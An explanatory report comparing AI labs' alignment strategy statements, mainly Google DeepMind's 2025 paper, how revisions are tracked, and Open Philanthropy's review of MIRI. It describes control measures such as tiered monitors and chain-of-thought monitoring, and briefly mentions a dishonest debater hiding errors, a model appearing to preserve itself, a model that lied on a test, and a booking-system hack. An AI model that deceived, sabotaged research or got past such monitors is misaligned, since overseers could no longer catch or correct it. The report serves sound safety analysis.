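*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's announcement of the paper, uses slightly different terms. It calls mistakes "accidents" and defines misalignment as pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions. Its example is a system that, when asked for cinema tickets, hacks into the booking system to get seats other people have already taken. A system that pursued the wrong goal without harming anyone would be misaligned by the announcement's definition but not by the paper's, so it matters which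 definition critics quote.

### Two lines of defence against misalignment

Google DeepMind's first line of defence is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intend. The second is to limit the harm a model can do if that training fails.

The first line of defense begins with amplified oversight, the company's name for scalable oversight. The aim is to judge a model's output as well as a person could if they understood all of the model's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect. For example, if a model writes several thousand lines of code and hides a security flaw in them, a human reviewer would probably miss it. But the developers can train a second copy of the model to point out flaws in the first copy's work. If the second copy identifies the faulty line and explains how an attacker could exploit it, the reviewer only has to check that claim and, if it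 is correct, can give the first copy a lower score.

This technique is called debate, and the evidence for it was mixed when Google DeepMind wrote the paper. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, summarised experiments in which weaker AI models stood in for the human judge. On questions where the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate worked significantly worse than giving the judge the information. On other questions, a weak judge did no better with a debate than without one. The team also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate, which is necessary for debate to work on systems more capable than people. The debaters' arguments seemed good, so the team suspected that the judge models were bad at judging and planned to train them.

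Debate also has a theoretical problem, because a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones and hide the error in one of them, where its opponent can't find it. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, reported some progress on this problem, but most of the team's recent experiments on debate were still unpublished. They also described a study in which evidence gathered by an AI system helped people a lot in checking facts, but also showing them the system's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and become less accurate.

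Even with perfect oversight, a model could still generalise badly to unfamiliar situations. Shah and colleagues therefore proposed robust training, in which developers search for situations where the model fails and add them to its training.

The second line of defence borrows from computer security and treats the model like an employee who might be disloyal. The company would restrict what the model can reach, log what it does and run it in secure environments. It would also check all of the model's outputs with a monitor that is cheaper to run, and examine the most suspicious ones with a more capable, expensive monitor. If the model took a million actions a day and the first monitor flagged one in a hundred, the second would have to check only 10,000 a day. This arrangement depends on the first monitor not overlooking the dangerous actions.

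The second line of defence, controlling a misaligned model, can't replace the first, which is aligning it. Shah and colleagues expected that if anyone ever developed superintelligence, earlier AI systems would probably have taken over alignment research from people by then. An aligned model would try its best to align its successor. Tight control might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but the model could still do poor research or sabotage it, and people would find that hard to detect. Shah and colleagues disagreed with OpenAI's 2022 decision to make automated alignment research its main aim, and regarded automation as a way to speed the work up. But they also wrote that AI would ultimately have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on AI safety, so both companies' plans eventually rely on AI for most of that work.

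### The five assumptions

Shah and colleagues listed five assumptions about how AI will develop, with the evidence for each and what it implied for their approach.

| Assumption | What the approach takes from it | What is in doubt if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI will keep coming from current methods, which apply growing amounts of computing power and data to learning and search | Amplified oversight, robust training and monitoring | Much of the approach, if developers adopt very different methods |
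| AI progress will not stop at human level | Oversight with help from AI | The need for that help |
| Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and it could be before 2030 | Methods that developers can apply at any time | The choice to leave out slower, more theoretical research |
| AI may greatly speed up AI research | Using AI to speed up safety research too | The urgency of doing so |
| Capabilities will not jump far ahead of computing power, data and research effort | A focus on dangers that researchers can already foresee | The decision to postpone work on other dangers |

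A critic who doubts one of these assumptions can use the list to work out how much of the approach depends on it. For instance, Shah and colleagues conceded that if a very different kind of AI replaced today's, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. A critic who expects that change can therefore challenge the approach without showing that debate is a bad technique. If current methods stopped producing progress, much of the research would become less relevant, but so would the danger it was meant to address.

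The third assumption explains why the paper has so little in common with MIRI's 2014 agenda. Google DeepMind wanted methods it could use immediately if AGI came soon, so it left out agent foundations, MIRI's kind of theoretical research. The paper still says that somebody should invest in this research, and that Google DeepMind would be keen to use the results if there was enough evidence that they helped.

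### Testing the assumption of continuity

The fifth assumption, which Shah and colleagues called approximate continuity, is a good one to test against the events of 2026. They allowed for surprises that were rare, not too large and confined to narrow skills. They found a few cases in which a model suddenly became good at a task its predecessors had failed. GPT-4 did this on a test called Hindsight Neglect, but its training probably used about ten times as much computing power as the previous model's. Average scores across many tasks rose much more steadily.

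The assumption covers how capabilities grow with the resources that go into developing them, but not how fast those resources will grow. Suppose models improve by one step whenever the resources double. If the resources double every year, safety researchers have a year to prepare for each step. If automated researchers make them double every month, safety researchers have only a month, even though progress relative to resources is as smooth as before.

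Amodei's September 2026 report of AI speeding up AI research is better evidence for the fourth assumption, that AI may greatly speed up such research, than against continuity. Work done by AI counts as research effort, and Google DeepMind would expect more of it to bring faster progress. To refute continuity, a critic would have to show that capabilities had grown much faster than the computing power, data and research effort behind them.

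Amodei's report gives reason to question a decision that Google DeepMind based on the assumption that AI progress would be continuous. Shah and colleagues postponed work on two dangers. One was goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it reasons and learns after training. The other was whatever new risks superintelligence might bring. They expected to see these dangers coming in time to respond, provided that safety research sped up along with capabilities research. In 2025 they thought AI would probably accelerate both at similar rates, at least at first, because the two involve many of the same tasks. They put off deciding what to do if capabilities research pulled ahead.

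Shah was still fairly confident about this in December 2025. He argued to Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that a company could use the same AI system to speed up both kinds of research if it was willing to devote computing power to safety. That is a significant condition, given how OpenAI reportedly treated its Superalignment team. Shah was more worried about governance, because it requires different skills and he doubted the people who do it would want to use AI to work faster.

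If continuity failed, Google DeepMind's access controls and monitors would still be useful for the models it had designed them for. But the company would lose its main reason for believing it could prepare for the next model in time. Amplified oversight might also fail, since Shah and colleagues thought it could probably handle a system moderately more capable than its overseers, but not necessarily superintelligence.

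Even if the assumption holds, it applies only to what models can do. Shah told Wiblin that a model's tendency to misbehave could change a lot from one version to the next, because small changes in training can have large effects. So one model's good behaviour is weak evidence that the next will behave well, even if capabilities improve smoothly.

### What the authors said about the paper's standing

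Shah and colleagues described their approach as exploratory, as a research agenda, and as "a roadmap rather than a solution". In the announcement, Dragan and colleagues presented the paper as a starting point for conversations with the rest of the industry. None of these descriptions makes the paper a set of commitments.

The paper is still quite definite about what the company intended to do. It lists four steps for dealing with misalignment: train the model with good oversight, find the situations where oversight is needed, defend against models that are misaligned anyway, and test how well these measures work. Critics can fairly hold the company to this as a description of its strategy. But the steps come with no deadline and no share of computing power, so nobody could show that Google DeepMind had missed a target, as OpenAI's critics tried to do with its 20 per cent pledge.

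The paper's closest thing to a standard of proof is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. In 2025 Google DeepMind thought it could still argue that its models were not capable of causing severe harm even if they tried, but it warned that this argument might soon stop working. It would then argue that monitoring and other safeguards would catch a misaligned model before it did serious damage. In December, Shah expected the company to rely on this kind of argument in the medium term, at least for misalignment and for its own internal use of Gemini, its main family of models. To test such an argument, people take control of the model and try to cause harm despite the safeguards.

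The day after the announcement, Google (2025) promoted the paper on its blog as "our views on AGI safety and security". This is further evidence that the paper represents the company, but it doesn't show whether all thirty authors agree with every part. Shah's interviews, for example, are evidence of what he thinks, but not necessarily of what his co-authors think.

The paper presents an approach that is expected to change as new ideas and evidence appear. Some of its forecasts look only five years ahead, to 2030, partly on the grounds that planning much further is hard in such a fast-moving field.

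Shah told Wiblin that a more general reason for not making firm commitments is that researchers keep changing their minds about what works. Two or three years earlier, many people had wanted to train models on more writing about alignment to make them better at alignment research. By late 2025, Shah thought the prevailing opinion was closer to the reverse, because such writing might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or show it how to get around its developers' safeguards. A company that had promised to include the material would have been stuck with a bad policy.

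This is a strong argument against promising to use a particular method, but a much weaker one against promising to tell readers when the method changes, which would have had no downside in Shah's example.

### Earlier accounts of the strategy

The 2025 paper was the most complete in a series of statements from the company's safety researchers. An early one, a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that Vika (2018) introduced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, ICLR's description of a conference workshop on the same three topics, describes specification as defining what a system is for, robustness as designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does. Ortega and Maini wrote that their views would "inevitably evolve", but all three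 ideas are still recognisable in the 2025 paper's oversight, robust training and monitoring.

In March 2023 DeepMind's alignment team posted on a research forum the slides from a talk about its plan. The team wanted to steer training towards aligned models, with methods such as scalable oversight, and to detect dangerous models through interpretability and capability tests. It said its plan put less emphasis than OpenAI's on using AI for alignment research. The slides were much less official than the later paper, and the team added a disclaimer that DeepMind had not formally endorsed them and that they were not a complete plan.

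Some people evidently took the post for the team's strategy because its original title had described it that way. The team gave the post a more modest title and added a note at the top explaining why.

In their 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues described the team's "big bets" over the previous year and a half as amplified oversight, interpretability, and work on whether models had dangerous capabilities. They admitted that these did not necessarily add up to a systematic way of dealing with the risk, and announced that they were revising their whole approach. They said the new version would need more work on how models behave in unfamiliar situations, including monitoring and adversarial training. The resulting longer paper, published in April 2025, included all of this.

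### Changes since April 2025

The paper is on arXiv, a server that keeps every dated version of a paper, so readers can easily check for edits. When Shah and Farquhar recommended the paper in July 2026, they mentioned no new version, but they did announce several changes in the team's research.

One change concerned interpretability. In 2024 the team had focused on sparse autoencoders, tools that break down the activity inside a neural network into separate features that people can try to interpret. It then tried using them for practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere. By July 2026 its researchers were choosing important problems first, then using whatever knowledge of a model's internals helped solve them. They had helped build misuse detectors that Google uses in its products. They had also investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve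 itself, and found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour.

This doesn't contradict the 2025 paper, in which interpretability only supported the two lines of defence and sparse autoencoders were not essential. But Shah and colleagues also wrote that the field still needed significant investment in "basic science", which has a lower priority under the new approach. The paper alone therefore gives a slightly outdated picture of the interpretability team's work.

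The team's attitude to current models changed more. In 2024, a reader of the forum version of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* asked why the team didn't concentrate on safety methods it could test on existing systems. A team member replied that doing only this would slow its research roughly tenfold, and that it should not be the team's main activity while models were "still not that capable". By July 2026 the team had an area of work called Deep Alignment, whose researchers work with Gemini's developers and try to get their methods into the finished models. Shah and Farquhar explained that the models that would speed up AI research would probably be similar enough to current ones for the lessons to carry over. If progress was very fast, they said, near-future versions of Gemini might do that research themselves.

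The team had also invested much more in reading models' chains of thought. The 2025 paper had listed having a model explain its reasoning as one of several design options, but Shah and Farquhar now put work on chains of thought first among the team's highlights. They argued that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard enough problem, so a monitor should find useful information there, even if what the model writes about easy problems is often misleading.

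Google DeepMind announced all of these changes elsewhere, in posts on the team's blog and the forum. In June 2026, it published a separate roadmap for AI agents, which stresses limiting harm if alignment fails, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026).

Shah and Farquhar expect to depend more on the second line of defence if models stop reasoning in text that people can follow. In December 2025, Shah's median estimate was that chain-of-thought monitoring would last another four to five years. Nine months later, Pachocki reported that OpenAI could already rely on it less. If Gemini develops the same way, Google DeepMind will need the second line of defence sooner than Shah expected.

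## How often were the statements revised, and could an outsider tell?

OpenAI has replaced its 2022 statement three times, and MIRI has twice replaced part of its 2014 agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not replaced theirs. Outsiders could learn of most changes, but rarely from the original document or the page that hosts it.

| Organisation | Date of statement | Edits in place found | Replacements | Months to first replacement | Where readers could learn of changes | Does the original page point to a successor? |
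|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 23 December 2014 | 1, possibly 2 | 2, both partial | 19 | New title and 2016 agenda flagged at the source; rewritten text not flagged; later plans announced elsewhere | Only to the 2016 agenda |
| OpenAI | 24 August 2022 | 1 | 3 | 10 | Edit not announced; replacements announced elsewhere | No |
| Anthropic | 8 March 2023 | 0 | 0 | None in almost 45 | Some changes of position announced elsewhere, others not announced | It has no successor |
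| Google DeepMind | April 2025 | 0 | 0 | None in 20 | Changes of research direction announced elsewhere | It has no successor |

### Counting rules

An edit in place counts here if two copies of a document from different dates differ in wording and a copying error is unlikely to explain the difference. Differences in capitals, numbering and layout don't count. Changes that appeared together count as one edit, so MIRI's rewritten argument and the one sentence missing from OpenAI's page each count as one. Anthropic's count is zero because whoever copied its post to the EA Forum could easily have introduced the few small differences.

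A plan counts as replaced if the organisation later published a document explaining how it would solve or study alignment in general, even if the new plan took over only part of the old one's role. For MIRI, these documents are the July 2016 machine learning agenda and the November 2018 post on research directions. For OpenAI, they are the Superalignment announcement, the 2025 snapshot and Pachocki's September 2026 essay.

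Several of these choices are debatable:

- Pachocki's essay carries one person's name, so a strict reader might count only two replacements for OpenAI. A generous one might add the livestream of October 2025 and the proposal of November 2026, which makes five.
- MIRI kept working on the 2014 problems after both of its new plans. If only a full replacement counts, the earliest candidate is the strategy post of January 2024, after 108 months, and that was mainly a plan to halt AI development.
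- Google DeepMind's roadmap for AI agents could count as a partial replacement, which would put its first one at 14 months.
- The 2025 paper itself took over from earlier accounts by Google DeepMind's researchers. Someone who started with one of those would not give the company a zero.

The table leaves out lapses because a lapse usually has no date. The zeros for Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore mean only that the documents still stand. Both companies have nonetheless changed some of their research priorities.

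A high count isn't necessarily a bad sign either. OpenAI has the most replacements partly because it kept publishing its new plans. A company that changed direction just as often but published nothing would show fewer replacements in the table and be harder to criticise.

### What four cases can show

The four statements stood for about 94 months in total, counting each until its first replacement or the present (19 + 10 + 45 + 20). Two were replaced in that time, MIRI's after 19 months and OpenAI's after 10, which works out to one first replacement every 47 months. Averaging only those two would give a little over a year, but would leave out the two statements that nobody has replaced. Two replacements are far too few for a reliable estimate. If a replacement is equally likely in any month, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 13 months to 32 years.

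The four documents are also not a random sample. They are prominent, come from widely watched organisations, and are still online. A statement its publisher had deleted would be much less likely to appear in a comparison like this.

Either MIRI's rewritten report or OpenAI's missing sentence is enough to show that the wording of a strategy statement can change without notice.

### How an outsider can detect a change

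The date on a page is the easiest thing to check, but a publication date shows only when the page first appeared. A "last updated" date shows that the page has changed, but readers have to find out what changed unless the publisher adds a note.

arXiv solves this problem for papers, because readers can compare the dated versions it keeps. But it can't reveal a change of strategy that the authors never wrote into the paper, such as Google DeepMind's new approach to interpretability. A report number is less helpful, since MIRI used the same one for two different texts.

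For ordinary web pages, outsiders mostly rely on copies saved by others, such as the dated captures in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. If a sentence is in the March capture but not the June one, somebody probably removed it between those dates. The captures don't show exactly when, and they miss any text that was added and removed in between. A passage missing from a capture may also have been on the page all along, because some pages load part of their text only when a visitor clicks on it.

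Forum users sometimes paste a whole post into a discussion on the day it comes out, which preserves the wording even if no archive captured the page. But people correct small errors or drop formatting as they paste, so a second, independent copy helps a great deal, as it did with OpenAI's post.

Outsiders who have two versions of a statement can use a program to compare them line by line and mark additions and deletions. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, did this with the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings. He extracted the wording for each year from 2016 to 2024 and had an AI coding tool store the texts as successive versions in git, which programmers use to track changes to code. He backdated each version to its year, and git then displayed every edit in order.

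The program finds differences in wording but can't show whether they matter or whether anyone intended them. If a line drops out by accident when a company redesigns its website, the comparison looks the same as if a lawyer had deleted it. Automated monitors also pick up many trivial changes, which somebody then has to rate for importance. In May 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that alerts people to changes in companies' policies, recorded that OpenAI had removed the words "Services agreement |" from the header of its business terms. Two days earlier it had recorded formatting changes to three links in another OpenAI policy. It rated both as low in importance.

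If a company uploads a new PDF under the old file name, the link stays the same, so a monitor that reads only the page will miss the change. The monitor has to download the file each time and compare it with the previous copy. A quick way is to compare their hashes, short codes computed from the files that will almost certainly differ if anything in the file has changed. But the hash also changes if someone exports the same text again, so when the hashes differ, the texts still have to be compared.

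To tell what changed in a statement, an outsider has to compare the old and new versions, not just read the company's announcement. In April 2025 OpenAI published an update to its Preparedness Framework, the company's main frontier safety framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular use). According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

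The word "quietly" in a news story is therefore a poor guide to whether a company announced a change. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) also used the word when reporting a third-party review that found leading AI companies had backed away from some safety protocols. A critic who wants to accuse a company of hiding changes has to check each one separately, starting with what the company published at the time.

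### Who watches the pages

Few people will do this regularly for every company, so critics rely heavily on a few monitors. One is the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that started in early 2024. It is funded by donations, and most of the people in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. Its Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. A separate Seoul Tracker follows 16 technology organisations that promised at a 2024 summit in South Korea to adopt policies on dangerous capabilities, and assesses each on five components.

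Tracking violations matters because a company can depart from a policy without changing its text, and comparing versions of the policy won't reveal that. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project's newsletter. In August 2025 the AI company xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

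The Midas Project also campaigns for companies to change their behavior, so its interpretations deserve more scrutiny than its before-and-after texts, which anyone can check. In September 2026, it accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times that year. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

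Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, which *Introducing AI Lab Watch* describes as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He collected actions that companies could take to improve safety and scored each company on what it was doing. The scores were more useful for judging a company's practices than for catching edits, since a score can stay the same while the text behind it changes. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, although he said he might return to it or hand it over. Its scorecard now describes the companies as they were more than a year ago.

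Other monitors cover more documents but were designed for different readers. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection checks 56 documents from 11 AI services twice a day. It began on 11 November 2025, so it has no record of earlier edits, and it covers the terms of use for companies' products. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms and had recorded 9,467 separate provisions by the autumn of 2026. It includes safety frameworks, but much of its material concerns what companies do with customers' data. An alignment strategy is neither a policy nor a set of terms, so all of these projects could easily miss an edit to one.

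One person could track revisions to the four alignment statements by saving dated copies and comparing them, and most of the effort would go into deciding which differences mattered. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that does this in git for Australian government agencies' statements on AI, which the government lists in a central register without version history. The project borrowed the method from researchers who had used it on privacy policies.

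### "Safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

Tax-exempt organisations in the United States must describe their mission in an annual return. Willison pointed out that this description has some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation is keeping to its purpose. For 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's stated mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shortened the mission to ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

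The return came out in November 2025. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, wrote in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that he noticed the missing word while reviewing the form. Willison published his comparison in February 2026, and Fortune covered the story ten days later.

Gioino wrote in Fortune that every earlier filing included "safely." Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI first added the word in its return for 2022, so it appeared in only two returns out of nine. The article's broader point holds, because every earlier return mentioned safe AI in some form and the 2024 return did not. But OpenAI could correctly object to a critic who wrote that it had deleted a founding promise to benefit humanity "safely."

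In its announcement of the restructuring, OpenAI wrote that it had "rephrased" its mission, and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity." The announcement was not a reply to questions about the tax return, and it doesn't explain why the reference to safety had to be removed. However, the new sentence is close to the mission in OpenAI's Charter, and the company still mentions safety when it discusses the mission online. Ebrahim thought people would find it hard to hold the boards of the nonprofit foundation and the company responsible for safety if neither mission mentioned it.

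The returns give outsiders very good evidence of a change in wording, because each is a separate dated document and the older ones remain public. Even so, the return had been out for about three months before Willison and Fortune wrote about it.

### The White House commitments on Anthropic's website

In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta agreed to voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration had proposed, including security tests before release and ways of marking AI-generated content. Anthropic later set up a web page to track its promises. The page covered 72 of them at launch, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. Few visitors would notice if a promise were removed from a list that long.

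The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* reported the findings on 6 March 2025. The removed commitments included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to do research on bias and discrimination. Commitments on AI-generated sexual images remained.

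Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, denied that the company had changed its position. He replied to the Midas Project that the removal "isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion", that Anthropic was working on a fix, and that it still followed the commitments. It was natural to suspect a political motive, because Donald Trump had recently returned to the presidency and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. But a change of president would not have released Anthropic from the commitments. Under the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

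By 28 August 2025, Anthropic had restored the White House commitments to the page, as the fourth of eight sets. This is consistent with Clark's account, but also with Anthropic having dropped the commitments on purpose and changed its mind when somebody noticed. The page doesn't show which happened. A volunteer-supported monitor had found the deletion and got a public answer from a co-founder.

Anthropic now keeps half-yearly archives of the page, going back to January 2025. They make it much easier to check what the company was promising at a given time. But if each archive holds only one copy of the page, the archives would not show that an entry had been removed in March and restored in May.

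## What happened when a funder tried to review MIRI's agenda?

MIRI's 2014 agenda was public, and MIRI staff answered questions about it at length, but the funder Open Philanthropy still could not find a convincing account of why the research mattered. In 2016 it gave MIRI a third of the annual sum it had considered giving. Over the next six years several people tried to reconstruct MIRI's argument, and the most thorough attempt found four versions of it.

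### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy and MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months for review. Open Philanthropy wanted the selection to lean towards work by newer staff, so that it could judge what further hires might contribute. It also wanted to avoid papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisors. Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned systems that reason about systems like themselves, so the reviewers saw work on only two of the agenda's six topics.

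Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive. Each of the four results MIRI had written up went to two of them for review. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was confidential and not yet written up. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after hearing a presentation.

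Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially how it would make advanced AI safer. He talked to MIRI's staff many times. The advisors and the funder's staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

### What the reviewers concluded

The advisors generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to reach. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

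Most reviewers found MIRI's progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and its advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison summarised a conversation and wasn't a measurement. One donor who knew Oxford's mathematics students thought it unfair, partly because stating a new problem precisely can be harder than solving it.

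The main exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on programs that replace themselves. Suppose a program installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe, and the new version must do the same for its successor. Gödel's theorems show that a consistent formal system of the kind needed for such proofs can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't fully trust a successor that reasons with the same system. Fallenstein and Kumar gave each version slightly stronger assumptions than the next. For example, a program with ten layers of trust can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight.

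This paper's outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, according to Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One advisor thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. The advisor expected AI systems to rely mostly on heuristics and doubted that problems with proving theorems would affect those systems much.

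Reviewers were harsher about a paper on making predictions when the correct answers arrive later and later. One wrote that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive its main results in "a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a rigorous argument. This second reviewer also reported several problems in the proof.

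Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It might have given nothing if it had been sure of its conclusions, but it called its judgement about relevance "particularly tentative" and wrote that it was "not confident we fully understand MIRI's research". Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early and bringing technical people into the field.

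Open Philanthropy hoped that MIRI's newer machine learning agenda would turn out better, but did not review it thoroughly because very little of the work existed yet.

### MIRI's predictions

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI how it expected them to go. MIRI answered that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, also estimated the chance that outside reviewers would consider each paper "good". He published the estimates after the grant decision, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016).

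| Result | Subject | Predicted chance of "good" | Outside reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Programs that check proofs about their successors | 10% | Impressed, though only one person reviewed it |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that respect logical relations between claims | 20% | Not very interested |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Predictions when answers arrive later and later | 8% | Thought it added little |
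| "Optimal Predictors" | Approximation algorithms treated in terms of probability | 25% | Very mixed |
| Logical induction | Learning to assign probabilities to mathematical claims | None given | No outside review |

Soares correctly predicted the general reception, but he had given only a 10 per cent chance to the paper that most impressed its outside reviewer. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. When a reviewer reported problems in a proof, Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

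If MIRI was right that good work would also get poor reviews, a donor could learn very little from the reviews. Suppose a donor thinks MIRI's research is equally likely to be good or poor, and expects an unimpressed review 80 per cent of the time if it is good and 95 per cent if it is poor. After an unimpressed review, the chance that the research is good falls only from 50 to about 46 per cent. But a donor who accepts MIRI's prediction loses the most obvious way of finding out whether MIRI is doing well. Open Philanthropy knew of the prediction and went ahead with the reviews because it saw no compelling alternative, apart from the long conversations it was already having.

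### MIRI's replies

MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and that the criticisms were reasonable. It thought the problem might be that its exposition was weak, or that the importance of its results was inherently hard to judge from the papers alone.

Soares, for example, objected to the selection of papers because he had counted "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result. He was interested in the relationship between them. Both papers concern claims that someone could settle by calculation but hasn't yet, such as whether a very distant digit of pi is 7. Ordinary probability theory assigns this claim a probability of either 0 or 1, because the answer already follows from the definition of pi, but a reasoner without time to do the calculation should assign it about one in ten.

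A system that reasons well about the digit needs two abilities. It should respect logic, so that its probabilities for 7 and for 3 never add up to more than 1. It should also learn from patterns, so that after seeing many digits it treats 7 and 3 as equally likely. Each paper gave a simple method for one ability. MIRI's researchers then noticed that the two methods did not fit together, and their attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction. A reviewer who judged one paper on its own would have missed most of this.

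Soares also thought "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" would have done better, and put its chance of a good outside review at 40 per cent or more. The paper is about how agents in a game can reason about one another. Jan Leike, later the first-named author of OpenAI's 2022 post, wrote it with Taylor and Fallenstein. MIRI had submitted it, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the funder's other criteria. One reason may have been that it built on earlier work by Christiano.

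The reviewers' doubts about relevance were harder to answer. Soares agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He studied logic because it was the simplest setting for examining a reasoner that lacks the time to work everything out. He argued that if an idealised reasoner fails at some task, a system that approximates it with heuristics will probably fail too.

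He traced most of the disagreement with the advisors to two beliefs. He thought aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be harder than they expected. He was also more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first. He planned to explain both beliefs in a series of blog posts "when I have time", so Open Philanthropy had to make its decision before MIRI had written them up.

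Soares added that choosing which problems to pursue was largely a matter of "inchoate mathematical intuitions" that are very hard to pass on. He later took some of the blame for the failure. Dewey had asked which specific failure each piece of research would prevent, and Soares had tried to answer directly when he should have explained that MIRI did not choose its research that way. When Dewey wrote down his understanding partway through the review, Soares found that it often differed from what he had meant.

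MIRI used the exchange to explain itself to donors that autumn. *MIRI update and fundraising case* lists assumptions behind MIRI's work, for example that smarter-than-human AI might be 15 or 150 years away, and that progress would probably speed up as AI approached human ability. These are good reasons to start alignment research early, but they don't explain why it should start with logical uncertainty.

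### Dewey's reconstruction

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design", or HRAD, the agenda's name for its work on how an agent should reason and make decisions. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed arguments for it. The results did not seem to capture MIRI's views and did not persuade them, so he fell back on a simpler version:

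1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason, developers will probably make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Developers should therefore begin by working out such an account.

Dewey agreed with much of this, including the point that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. But he knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, although several admired MIRI's research on other subjects, such as making systems accept correction.

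He thought mature HRAD research had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research, and about a 10 per cent chance once he allowed for other research. He was about 75 per cent confident that other approaches looked more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He argued that it would be hard for a system to reach a very harmful decision if people endorsed each step of its reasoning. This approach resembles the process-oriented learning that Anthropic favoured in 2023.

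These were rough personal estimates, and Dewey expected some of them to be wrong. He also thought a 10 per cent chance of significantly helping with such a serious problem justified some funding, particularly as few other funders would pay for the work. He thought MIRI was about the right size, and he was ambivalent about helping it grow.

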